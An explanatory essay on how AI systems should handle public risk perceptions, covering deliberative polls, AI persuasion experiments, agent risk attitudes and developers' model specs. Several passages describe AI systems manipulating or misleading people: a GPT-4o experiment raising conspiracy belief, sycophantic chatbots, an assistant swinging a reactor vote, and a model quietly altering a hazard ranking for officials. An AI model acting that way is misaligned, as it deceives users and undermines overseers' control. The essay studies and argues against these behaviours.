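Some of Kauk's results might suggest that models do more than repeat estimates from their training. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. If models have some knowledge of their own abilities, more capable ones might have more reason for concern. But letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best guess, as one would expect if they were mostly repeating a figure from their training.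 Newer models agreed with each other more closely, but Kauk points out that they may simply share more training data.

AI is also the developers' own product. A company might want its model to play down the danger to avoid regulation, or to play it up because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Kauk's data don't show that any developer has done either. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, which suggests no obvious motive. But if every developer pushed its models in the same direction, comparing models from different companies wouldn't reveal it.

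Questioning the same model before and after its developer trains it in how to answer users could reveal such influence. Another test, suggested by Kauk, is to train a model without the published estimates and see whether it still arrives at 10 percent. Until someone does this, a model that discusses AI risk should mention who built it and refer the user to outside sources. AI researchers also have a stake in the answer, but they work for many employers and disagree openly.

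### Which mistakes can a model correct?

A model has strong grounds for correcting people about a risk when someone has already counted the deaths. If a user thinks tornadoes kill more Americans than diabetes, an assistant can look up the official figures and cite their source, so the user doesn't have to trust its memory or motives. It can do the same for a nervous flyer who thinks driving is safer, or a homeowner who doesn't know how many people radon kills.

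An AI has weaker grounds for correcting people when scientists disagree. Suppose studies of a chemical put the lifetime risk of cancer at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. A model can tell someone who believes the risk is 1 in 10 that no study supports this, and it can explain who paid for each study and why the results differ. But it shouldn't pick a figure in the middle and treat everyone who favors another figure in the range as mistaken.

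For a risk with no track record, such as extinction caused by AI, a model can still correct mistakes about related facts. If a user thinks all experts dismiss the danger, it can tell them that many don't. It can also point out contradictions, such as a belief that a catastrophe is more likely in the next ten years than in the next hundred. But it has no good grounds for telling a voter who puts the risk at 1 percent or 40 percent that the true figure is 10 percent. If it used 10 percent to calculate what that voter would want from AI regulation, it would be replacing the voter's opinion with an average of other people's and calling the result a fact-corrected preference.

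## Can people be informed instead of overruled?

When an AI has reliable figures, it could give them to people and then follow whatever they decide. This seems to avoid the responsiveness dilemma, the choice between acting on people's mistakes and ignoring their values. If a town's residents learn the facts before they state a preference, that preference is their own and based on good evidence, and nobody has to guess what they would have wanted if they had known the facts.

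Informing people instead of overruling them fails if they don't take in the facts, or if whoever informs them changes more than their factual beliefs. Happyville's residents heard a good explanation many times and didn't believe it. A better persuader might have convinced them that their water was safe, but the same skill could have persuaded them to drink water that really was poisoned.

### Ranking risks around a table

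After EPA's staff ranked environmental problems in 1987, others tried similar exercises, but they described risks in different ways and rarely checked whether a second group would reach the same ranking. A team at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more careful procedure, which Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) described in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*. A typical session runs like this:

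1. Participants read a summary of each risk. It gives the average deaths a year and the worst plausible event, but also how well scientists understand the risk and whether individuals can control their exposure.
2. Each person ranks the risks alone.
3. Each person says which of these features matter most. The researchers calculate a ranking from the answers, and the person considers why it differs from their own.
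4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking.
5. Each person makes a final ranking, which can depart from the group's.

People can catch probability neglect by comparing the calculated ranking with their own. If someone says that average deaths matter most but ranks the rarest hazard first, she has to decide whether the statement or the ranking reflects her view.

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), Morgan, DeKay and colleagues tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked dangers to pupils at an invented middle school. The average correlation between two managers' rankings rose from 0.59 to 0.86, although the managers didn't always agree about which features mattered. Agreement also grew in a Chinese trial described in *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks*.

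In 2012, 26 members of the public in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica spent five or six hours being briefed on ten threats to the United States and ranking them. They were most concerned about pandemic flu, hurricanes and earthquakes, and least about anthrax and cyber-attacks. Friedman's respondents, who weren't briefed, ranked terrorism third among 100 risks as a priority for government spending. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because concern isn't the same as a spending priority and 26 volunteers can't represent a country. But *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared a deliberative ranking of such threats with a national survey, and found that the ranking was better informed and showed less evidence of bias.

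People may converge because they have learned the same facts or because they give in to the group. A regression on the 2012 rankings gave these weights:

$$\text{final rank} \approx 0.36 \times \text{own first rank} + 0.66 \times \text{group's rank}$$

The group's view counted for nearly twice as much as the person's own earlier view. Participants said the sessions encouraged different opinions, but people who defer to a group may not notice it.

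The groups still disagreed about one threat, a terrorist nuclear bomb, which they ranked first, third and sixth. This was largely because participants couldn't agree how likely it was, and the briefing gave a very wide range. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000), in *2000 Progress Report*, argue that officials need a "thick description" of such disagreements as well as the ranking. An AI that reported only the average rank would hide this factual disagreement.

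### Three countries discuss nuclear power

If fear of reactors came only from ignorance, informed discussion should reduce it everywhere. Deliberative polls, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed, come close to testing this. Organizers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing papers, let them question rival experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again.

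In August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima accident, Japan held a deliberative poll on whether nuclear power should supply 0, 15, or 20 to 25 percent of the country's electricity by 2030. Support for the zero option rose by about 5 points, to 47 percent, according to Eco-Business' *Japan citizens favor zero nuclear in debate over energy options*. The participants had become better informed, but *Nuclear Energy Policy and National Deliberative Poll* reports that they could find no authority they trusted on the main questions, not even nuclear specialists. They may also have been unusually interested in the issue, since only 285 of the 6,849 people organizers telephoned attended.

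South Korea used a similar process in 2017 to decide whether to finish two reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) describes how a committee interviewed about 20,000 people by telephone and invited 500 of them to deliberate. They received a 70-page book in which, according to Participedia, each side wrote its own chapter. A month later, 471 people voted, and 59.5 percent wanted to finish the reactors. *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*, from the industry's World Nuclear News, reports that support had grown in every age group. But a majority also wanted the country to depend less on nuclear power. An AI that recorded only whether Koreans were for or against nuclear power would have missed that they wanted to finish these reactors and still reduce the country's dependence on nuclear power.

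In 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy online in 104 small groups. The organizers reported in Persuasion's *Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?* that the share of Republicans who accepted that humans are warming the planet rose from 35 to 54 percent, and that participants' average score on factual questions rose from 62 to 78 percent. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear reactors, and a majority of Republicans also backed them. Fishkin's team reports in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* that participants' opinions shifted significantly on 66 of 72 questions, while opinions in a comparison group of 661 people barely changed.

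Almost all of the shifts favoured stronger action on climate change, so a sceptic might suspect that the briefing papers were slanted. In reply, Fishkin's team can cite a 2019 event where people moved to the left on four subjects but to the right on the economy.

Discussion therefore moved the Japanese away from nuclear power, and Koreans and Americans towards it. This is a problem both for technocrats who expect informed people to agree with the experts and for populists who treat fear of reactors as a settled value. Informed people's preferences seem to depend on whom they trust and what has just happened to them, so an AI will usually have to ask people what they want.

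### How long the effects last

The 2019 event brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that divided them most. Ten months later much of that movement had disappeared, and there seemed to be no lasting effect on policy views compared with a control group.

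Fishkin and colleagues expect people to drift back toward their earlier opinions once they return to their usual friends and news, but they don't think this defeats the purpose. They treat the opinions at the end of the weekend as the public's recommendation, given while the arguments are fresh.

An AI serving the same people ten months later would have to choose between their current view and the better-informed one they have abandoned. If they have only forgotten a death toll, it should remind them, because forgetting isn't a change of values. If they remember the facts but have changed their minds, the AI has more reason to follow their current view.

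The effect on voting lasted longer. A year after the event, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. People willing to spend a weekend in Dallas may have differed from the control group to begin with. But if the event caused even part of the gap, balanced information can still help one party.

### When discussion or correction backfires

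Discussion can also make people's views more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. In 2005 Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Sunstein gathered 63 Coloradans from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and had them discuss three issues, including an international treaty on global warming, with others from their own city. The discussions left the Boulder groups more strongly in favour of the treaty and the Colorado Springs groups more strongly against it.

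Members of a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and they don't want to seem less committed than the others. Deliberative polls reduce both problems by assigning people to groups at random and collecting their opinions privately. A user alone with an agreeable chatbot is more like a member of one of the Boulder groups, because the chatbot tends to give arguments for the side the user already favours.

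Correcting people directly has a mixed record. In 2014 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published an experiment with 1,759 American parents, some of whom read that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism. Reading this made parents less likely to believe the myth, but it also made those most hostile to vaccines less willing to vaccinate a future child. Such reversals seem to be rare. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people, and hardly ever found that a correction strengthened the false belief. Most people move towards the facts, but they don't necessarily change the decision that the false belief seemed to support.

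Kahan and his colleagues think correcting people on culturally divided issues fails because it threatens their identities. Part of their evidence comes from experiments by Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues, in which people judged opposing evidence more fairly after writing briefly about a value that mattered to them. In 2015 Kahan's group tried another way to reduce the threat, with about 3,000 people in the United States and England. Everyone saw a study which concluded that existing limits on emissions wouldn't prevent a climate disaster. People who tend to resent limits on industry took the study more seriously if they had first read about geoengineering, the use of technology to cool the planet.

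The writing exercise now looks unreliable. In 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues reported that a series of experiments with it, run by separate research teams, consistently found little effect on political attitudes or factual beliefs. Changing the proposed remedy may work better, because it gives people a real reason to be less defensive. For example, someone who fears that accepting climate science means shutting down factories has less to fear after learning that there are other options.

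### What conversations with AI change

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, a now outdated model. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a follow-up the next year, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts. This suggests that evidence changed people's minds, not just the experience of talking to an AI.

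But a conversation isn't always better than a leaflet. In 2025 Neil Sehgal and colleagues tested chatbots on 930 parents in three countries who were hesitant about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. A three-minute chat made parents more willing to vaccinate than no message did, but official health materials worked at least as well. After 15 days, only the effect of the official materials remained.

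Other experiments show that the same ability can mislead people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 models. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Costello and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, when told to, could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as effectively as it could lower it. Instructing it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. So an AI's success in changing someone's mind is not evidence that it was right.

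AI can also mediate between people without arguing for a position. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, drafts many possible group statements from participants' opinions. It then predicts how each participant would rank the statements and simulates an election to choose one. In experiments published in 2024, British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. But it doesn't check facts, so a group that was wrong about radon could agree on a well-written statement that repeats the mistake.

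The software that ran the 2021 climate discussions had a smaller role. It gave each speaker 45 seconds, prompted quiet people to speak, intervened when someone was rude, and asked the group whether it was ready to move on. The arguments came from the participants and the briefing papers. Participants rated it at least as highly as people at other events had rated human moderators, which suggests that AI could make such discussions much cheaper. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still expects the democratic gains from AI to remain "partial, fragile, and unevenly distributed" unless people also do the difficult human work.

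Sometimes people need to understand the risks of AI itself. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on warnings about using language models for health information. 500 Americans were randomly assigned to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a set of cards, each describing a risk with an example. On a five-point scale, average trust in the models was 3.13 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about general risks.

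The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be chance. People who knew more about AI were more confident if they had seen the cards, and people who dislike analytical thinking were less confident. The experiment didn't test whether people could tell good answers from bad ones, so the fall in trust may have made some of them too suspicious.

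### Informing or manipulating?

An AI can manipulate someone using only true statements. Suppose an assistant is trying to get the teacher to accept the nuclear reactor. To tell whether it is informing her or manipulating her, it would help to ask whether it would tell her what method it was using, present both benefits and harms, and accept an answer it judged unwise.

Disclosure rules out methods that work only in secret. The assistant could ask the teacher to write about a value she holds dear before showing her the accident figures. She could agree or refuse if it explained that this helps some people consider unwelcome evidence, but if it pretended to be making conversation, it would be treating her defences as an obstacle to get around. The same goes for choosing an argument because of her personality or late-night anxiety.

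To be balanced, the assistant would have to tell her about the 20 expected deaths from the gas plant, but also about nuclear waste, the cost of the reactor and how uncertain the accident estimate is. It should also give figures in more than one form. People shown the risk of driving over a lifetime found seat belts far more worthwhile than people shown the risk for one trip, so an adviser who always picks the more alarming form is steering people's choices. The cards in Zhou and colleagues' experiment described only risks, which is reasonable for studying warnings but would be a poor model for an assistant that helps someone decide whether to use AI at all.

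The last question matters once the teacher has heard everything and still prefers gas. The assistant can say that it disagrees, but it should then help with her letter as well as it would have with the opposite one. If it brings up a new argument every week until she gives in, her agreement is poor evidence of what she wants.

A method can do fairly well on all three questions and still push people in one direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He leads a research institute that holds this view and was promoting his book about it, so nobody was hiding the purpose. Kestin raised objections, and listeners could make up their own minds. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average risk estimate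 rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their confidence rose more than anyone else's. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The survey had no control group or follow-up, and nobody knows the true probability, so the results can't show whether the talk informed the audience or only persuaded them. A talk by an equally able optimist might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates.

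### One adviser for millions

One lecture reaches a few hundred people, and another speaker can answer it the next week. A popular assistant might have the same conversation with millions. Suppose ten million people vote on a reactor, and 51 percent are in favour. Four million of the voters use the same assistant, which moves just 3 percent of them from yes to no:

$$5{,}100{,}000 - 0.03 \times 4{,}000{,}000 = 4{,}980{,}000$$

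The reactor now loses the vote. No single conversation would look suspicious, and the developer may not have intended any of it. A newspaper can also sway an election, but its opponents can read what it prints and respond, which they can't do with private chats.

The shift would also be hard to spot afterwards. If the assistant exaggerates a danger, its users will tend to err in the same direction, so their mistakes won't cancel out as independent mistakes partly would. Many of the 40,000 comments that reach a state's environment department could repeat that error, each in different words. An AI that read the comments to learn what the public wants would then be learning partly from another AI, or from itself.

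A developer could test whether an assistant is informing users by comparing those who initially underestimate a risk with those who overestimate it. If the best estimate is that a hazard kills 100 people a year, users who thought it killed 10 should become more worried, and users who thought it killed 5,000 should become less worried. If both groups become more worried, the assistant is doing something other than informing them. Users who now accept the same figure should still disagree about what to do, because some object more than others to risks imposed on them. If they start to agree about that too, the developer should check what else the assistant has told them.

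## Does the answer depend on whom the AI acts for?

Whether an AI should act on a mistaken fear depends largely on whether the person who bears the risk also makes the decision. An assistant may advise millions of voters about a reactor, but they still decide how to vote. Other AI systems book travel, buy insurance or rank hazards themselves, and someone then bears a risk that the system chose.

### Advising one person

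Suppose the anxious traveller with a sister 600 miles away only wants advice about whether to fly or drive. The traveller makes the decision and bears most of the risk. The assistant need not defer to the traveller's belief that flying is more dangerous, and it should give the risk figures even if they are unwelcome. But it should defer almost completely to the traveller's values, because whether two hours of terror are worse than ten hours at the wheel can't be determined from data.

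A parent who asks an AI assistant about a preservative in their child's bread is deciding for someone else. If the parent wrongly rejects the preservative, the child eats different bread and loses nothing. If a similar mistake leads the parent to reject the measles vaccine, the child could become seriously ill and infect others. The assistant has no more power to decide about the vaccine than about the bread, but it has more reason to raise the danger of refusing the vaccine without being asked.

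Two leading developers have published detailed accounts of how they want their models to handle such conversations. OpenAI revised its account, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are avoiding harm, honesty, care and support for human agency. Honesty covers what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Supporting human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also doesn't want the model to tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

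In its new Model Spec, OpenAI warns against paternalism, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI thinks a model serves people badly if it follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval, but undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may point out an overlooked consequence and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of where that reflection will lead "as a decision the user has already made". This nearly rules out acting on idealized preferences, though GPT can still correct the user's factual mistakes and let them respond.

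Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leads to much the same advice. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies, to express no more or less confidence than the evidence supports, and to say plainly what clear evidence shows, even when that is unwelcome. Claude should hold back its own opinions mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

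Under either document, the assistant would tell the traveller that flying is safer and then help plan the drive. It wouldn't exaggerate the danger of driving to get the traveller to fly.

These documents describe the companies' goals, which their models sometimes don't meet. In March 2026 OpenAI published tests of how well its models complied with an earlier version of the Spec. The scores ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent. When OpenAI published the October version, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

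### Acting for one person

An agent with the traveller's credit card has to do more than report the odds, because it must choose how much risk to take. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report funded by OpenAI, illustrate the problem with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have an even chance of getting a table at the first and are certain of one at the second. If the better dinner is worth 5 to each of them, the mediocre one 2 and no dinner nothing, the comparison is

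$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2.5 > 2$$

Nate takes a chance on a better restaurant, but Kate books the mediocre one because she would rather be sure of a meal. They agree on the odds and on how good each dinner would be, so an agent that knew only those things could not book correctly for both.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design such an agent. A proxy represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude, so it would take gambles for Nate and avoid them for Kate. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer fixes the risk attitude or limits it to a narrow range, aiming to produce good outcomes. Human agents vary in a similar way. A personal assistant mostly follows terms agreed with the employer, while a lawyer must also obey professional rules that no client can waive.

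A proxy seems right for the traveller, whose money and comfort are at stake, but it should copy the traveller's risk attitude, not their risk perception. That is difficult if the agent learns by imitation, because a refusal to fly, like a vote to ban the factory, could come from either. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that when people treat low probabilities unusually, it can be hard to tell whether they are weighing the risk in their own way or making a mistake about probability.

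The case for limiting an AI's deference to its user's risk attitude is strongest when the user is reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two coin tosses. One pays 10 for heads and loses 1 for tails; the other pays 1,000,010 for heads and loses 1,000,001 for tails. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but the second has an even chance of ruin. An AI acting as a perfect proxy for someone who loves gambling might accept the second bet. If that person then couldn't repay a loan, the lender would bear a loss from a risk attitude it didn't share. Developers also have their own legal and moral responsibilities, even when the user wants to take the risk.

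So an agent can act as a proxy when the user bears the risk and as a tool when others do. The traveller may risk losing a deposit to get a cheaper ticket. But an agent driving a car should refuse to drive dangerously fast, however much its user enjoys speed, because the user can't consent to the risk on a pedestrian's behalf.

OpenAI's October revision moved the Spec slightly towards treating the AI as the user's proxy. Mowshowitz reports that users can now override the principle that GPT should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which they couldn't do before. The Spec's firmest prohibitions didn't change.

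### Why lotteries are a poor test

An agent has to measure a user's risk attitude before it can copy it. Economists often measure risk attitudes with hypothetical lotteries. In one common method, the multiple price list, a person repeatedly chooses between the same gamble and a sure sum that rises from row to row. The gamble might be a 50% chance of winning $100, and the sure sums might run from $10 to $90. Someone who switches to the sure sum at $30 is more cautious than someone who switches at $50.

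Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt such tests for two main reasons. Hypothetical choices don't predict what people do when the choice is real, and different methods give inconsistent results. Other research supports the second reason. In 2017 Andreas Pedroni and colleagues gave about 1,500 people six tests of risk-taking, and many people who looked cautious on one looked bold on another. The same year, Renato Frey and colleagues found that people's descriptions of their own risk-taking were more consistent, and more stable over time, than their behaviour in such tests.

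Lottery choices can also be impossible to reconcile with one another under the standard theory of rational choice. In a famous case from the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between these two bets:

- a certain $1 million
- an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing

Most people choose a certain $1 million over a bet with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But most prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. In both cases, choosing the riskier bet means giving up an 11 percent chance of $1 million for a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Most people refuse that exchange in the first case, where it means giving up certainty, but not in the second. An agent that measured their caution from one pair of bets would predict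 the wrong choice in the other.

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting by sorting users into broad classes of risk attitude, without trying to learn each person's exact preferences. Their doubts also apply to asking the two residents at what odds they would want to ban the factory. The answers can help separate beliefs from values, but an AI should check them against how the residents describe themselves and what they do when something is at stake.

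A plain question about flying is more useful than a set of lotteries for the traveller who asked the agent to book "nothing dangerous". The agent could say that the plane is safer and ask whether the traveller still wants to go by car. OpenAI wants GPT to check when it expects someone might not endorse a request on reflection, and Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Under both approaches, the agent would have to ask before booking the flight, even if it thought an informed traveller would want to fly.

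The agent can't ask about every water filter and extended warranty. It could use a cautious default for purchases that might injure someone and an ordinary one for purchases that only risk money, then show the traveller both settings. A monthly list of purchases would let the traveller correct the agent without dozens of interruptions.

### The same choice, a million times

A default that suits one user can look quite different when a developer installs it for everyone. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) asks whether an artificial agent stands in for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who can control many agents at once. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. Someone who takes the user's perspective will consider each choice by itself, while someone who takes the regulator's will consider the combined effect of all the choices.

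Suppose an AI dispatches a rescue team that can reach only one of two accidents. At the first it will certainly save one person. At the second it has an even chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A human dispatcher who faced this choice once could reasonably save the one person for certain. But suppose the same software faces 1,000 such choices across the country:

$$\text{always certain: } 1{,}000 \times 1 = 1{,}000 \text{ lives} \qquad\qquad \text{always gamble: } 1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 1{,}500 \text{ lives}$$

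If the rescues succeed or fail independently, the second policy will almost certainly save between 1,350 and 1,650 people. Caution that seemed reasonable in each case leads to about 500 more deaths in total, with hardly any uncertainty left to justify it.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, doesn't determine how cautious an AI should be. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, under this theory, someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor they were, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount of money. Many people would refuse the first bet and accept some version of the second. Thoma pointed out in a talk for the Global Priorities Institute that such combinations are irrational under the theory, but that it doesn't determine which attitude should change. A designer who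 wants a consistent agent therefore has to make that choice for the users.

The aggregate view can be wrong when nobody experiences the total. Suppose a $40 warranty covers a 5 percent chance of a $400 repair, so it costs twice the expected repair bill. If agents buy ten million of these warranties, users spend $400 million to avoid about $200 million in repairs. Users as a group lose money, but each user bears only their own repairs, and some may think the extra $20 is a fair price for not worrying. The rescue case is different because the people in the accidents never chose a cautious policy. If they had to choose a policy before knowing which accident they would be in, they would have good reason to prefer the one that saves more people.

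Even a single user makes the same choice many times. Someone whose agent buys 20 such warranties a year for 25 years will spend $20,000 to avoid roughly $10,000 in repairs. The agent should show the user that total, because a person can sensibly accept the price of one warranty but not of 500.

The choices of many agents can also affect one another. Thoma's short LSE article *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. A passenger has to take the behaviour of every other car as fixed, but a designer can ask which combination of driving styles would be safest for everybody. Similarly, an agent might sensibly tell one anxious user to leave town by the main road at the first report of a chemical leak. If 50,000 agents give that advice at once, the road jams and the people nearest the leak can't get out.

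Anthropic's constitution applies the aggregate view to requests that could help someone do harm. Claude usually can't verify who is asking, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the danger is so great, but it should help with requests that are harmless or useful enough even if most senders have bad intentions. Both documents give users considerable freedom to take their own risks, but one customer's consent doesn't justify a developer's policy that endangers everyone else.

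### Ranking hazards for the public

When an AI ranks 30 hazards for a state environment department, every resident bears the risks, and the authority to decide belongs to elected officials and the agencies they have empowered. The AI should base its estimates of harm on the evidence, but it cannot simply adopt one user's values. The department has to say how much consent, fairness and dread should count in the ranking, or the AI will choose those weights by default.

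*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines who should set such norms. It compares democratic approaches, in which the people an AI affects determine its norms, with "epistocratic" ones that rely on moral theories or on experts in ethics. These experts are different from the toxicologists whom technocrats want to put in charge of the facts. Someone can trust toxicologists about benzene and still deny that anyone is an expert on how much dread should count.

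Steingrüber and Baum point out that developers can't settle the dispute by choosing a training method. In constitutional AI, for instance, a developer trains a model on a list of principles that either philosophers or the public could write. Steingrüber and Baum divide the real task into three steps: identify the reasons that bear on a decision, measure how strong each reason is, and combine them into a verdict. For the state's AI, the reasons might include deaths, illness and lack of consent, and the verdict is the ranking.

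The case for democracy starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about which norms are correct and how to discover them. A developer therefore can't justify imposing norms by showing that they are correct. Advocates of democracy hope to justify norms politically instead, by giving everyone affected a say.

They can also argue that democracy produces better decisions. People may know better than experts what is good for them, although Steingrüber and Baum note that critics will cite votes in which people seem to have harmed their own interests. Another argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the electorate grows. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each voter is right 51 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time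 if each is right 49 percent of the time.

A small bias shared by most voters can therefore make a large electorate judge very badly instead of very well. The theorem also requires voters to be independent, and those who copy their neighbours' alarm aren't. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could use the theorem too, by voting among themselves. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to hold a public vote on how many people radon kills. It also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which people dispute when the question is about values, so it may not apply at all to a vote on how much dread should count.

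Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for democracy is that it could prevent illegitimate coercion. Its supporters would have to show that an AI's norms can coerce people, that this coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic process would make it legitimate, and that experts couldn't prevent it in another way. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's norms can usually switch to another, so coercion is hard to show unless one company dominates the market. It is easier to show when a state uses the AI, because residents can't opt out of decisions such as a budget.

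They conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggest combining expert judgment with public participation, along with safeguards against an AI monopoly. In one version, the public lists the relevant reasons and experts add any that people have missed. If the state used this for its hazards, residents might raise the smell from a dump or the unfairness of its location, and experts could add the radon that hardly anyone mentioned. Officials would then decide openly how much each reason counts, and the AI would do the calculation.

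### Governments already use AI on rules

Governments have begun to give AI parts of this work. In 2025 the Scottish government used Consult, a tool built by the British government, to analyse more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool grouped the responses into themes, which the British government reported were nearly identical to those officials had found. This is encouraging evidence that AI can summarize what people wrote. But an accurate summary leaves out the views of people who didn't write, so the same tool could summarize 40,000 comments on pollution perfectly without mentioning radon.

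American officials have gone further. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a tool built to find federal rules to abolish had helped the housing department make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. One employee said the tool had sometimes misread the law. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the transportation department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes ProPublica obtained, the department's top lawyer told colleagues the rules didn't need to be perfect, only good enough.

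These reports show how an AI could set a government's priorities among hazards without anyone deciding that it should, though none shows that this has happened. A draft safety rule contains judgments about how much risk is acceptable, and a hurried official may check the draft's grammar and legal citations without noticing those judgments.

OpenAI doesn't want its models to make such judgments for society. It wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It reasoned that if they did, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. The October Spec extends the warning about paternalism to a model that privately decides which future is the right one for society to choose. GPT therefore shouldn't quietly give dread no weight because it considers dread irrational, or quietly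 adjust the formula to rank radon higher.

Suppose the department tells the AI to rank hazards by the number of complaints. Under OpenAI's approach, the AI would warn officials that the ranking omits a hazard that kills many residents, then generally let them decide. Anthropic also asks Claude to support legitimate human oversight and to voice disagreement openly instead of working around its instructions. It wants Claude to weigh how likely and severe a harm to others would be, how many people it would affect and whether they had consented. The danger to families exposed to radon gives Claude a strong reason to object, but not to pass off a different ranking as the one officials requested.

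Officials might instead ask the AI to write that radon is harmless, to make the budget look better. Under both companies' commitments to honesty, the AI should refuse, because the department's authority to set priorities doesn't extend to facts such as how many people radon kills.

The harder cases lie between these two. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance where the values conflict. Neither company's document contains a rate for trading dread against deaths, and it would be worrying if one did, because the same rate would apply in every state that bought the model. The department has to choose the rate itself, preferably before it sees which hazards rank highest, because officials who choose afterwards can pick a rate that justifies the budget they already wanted.
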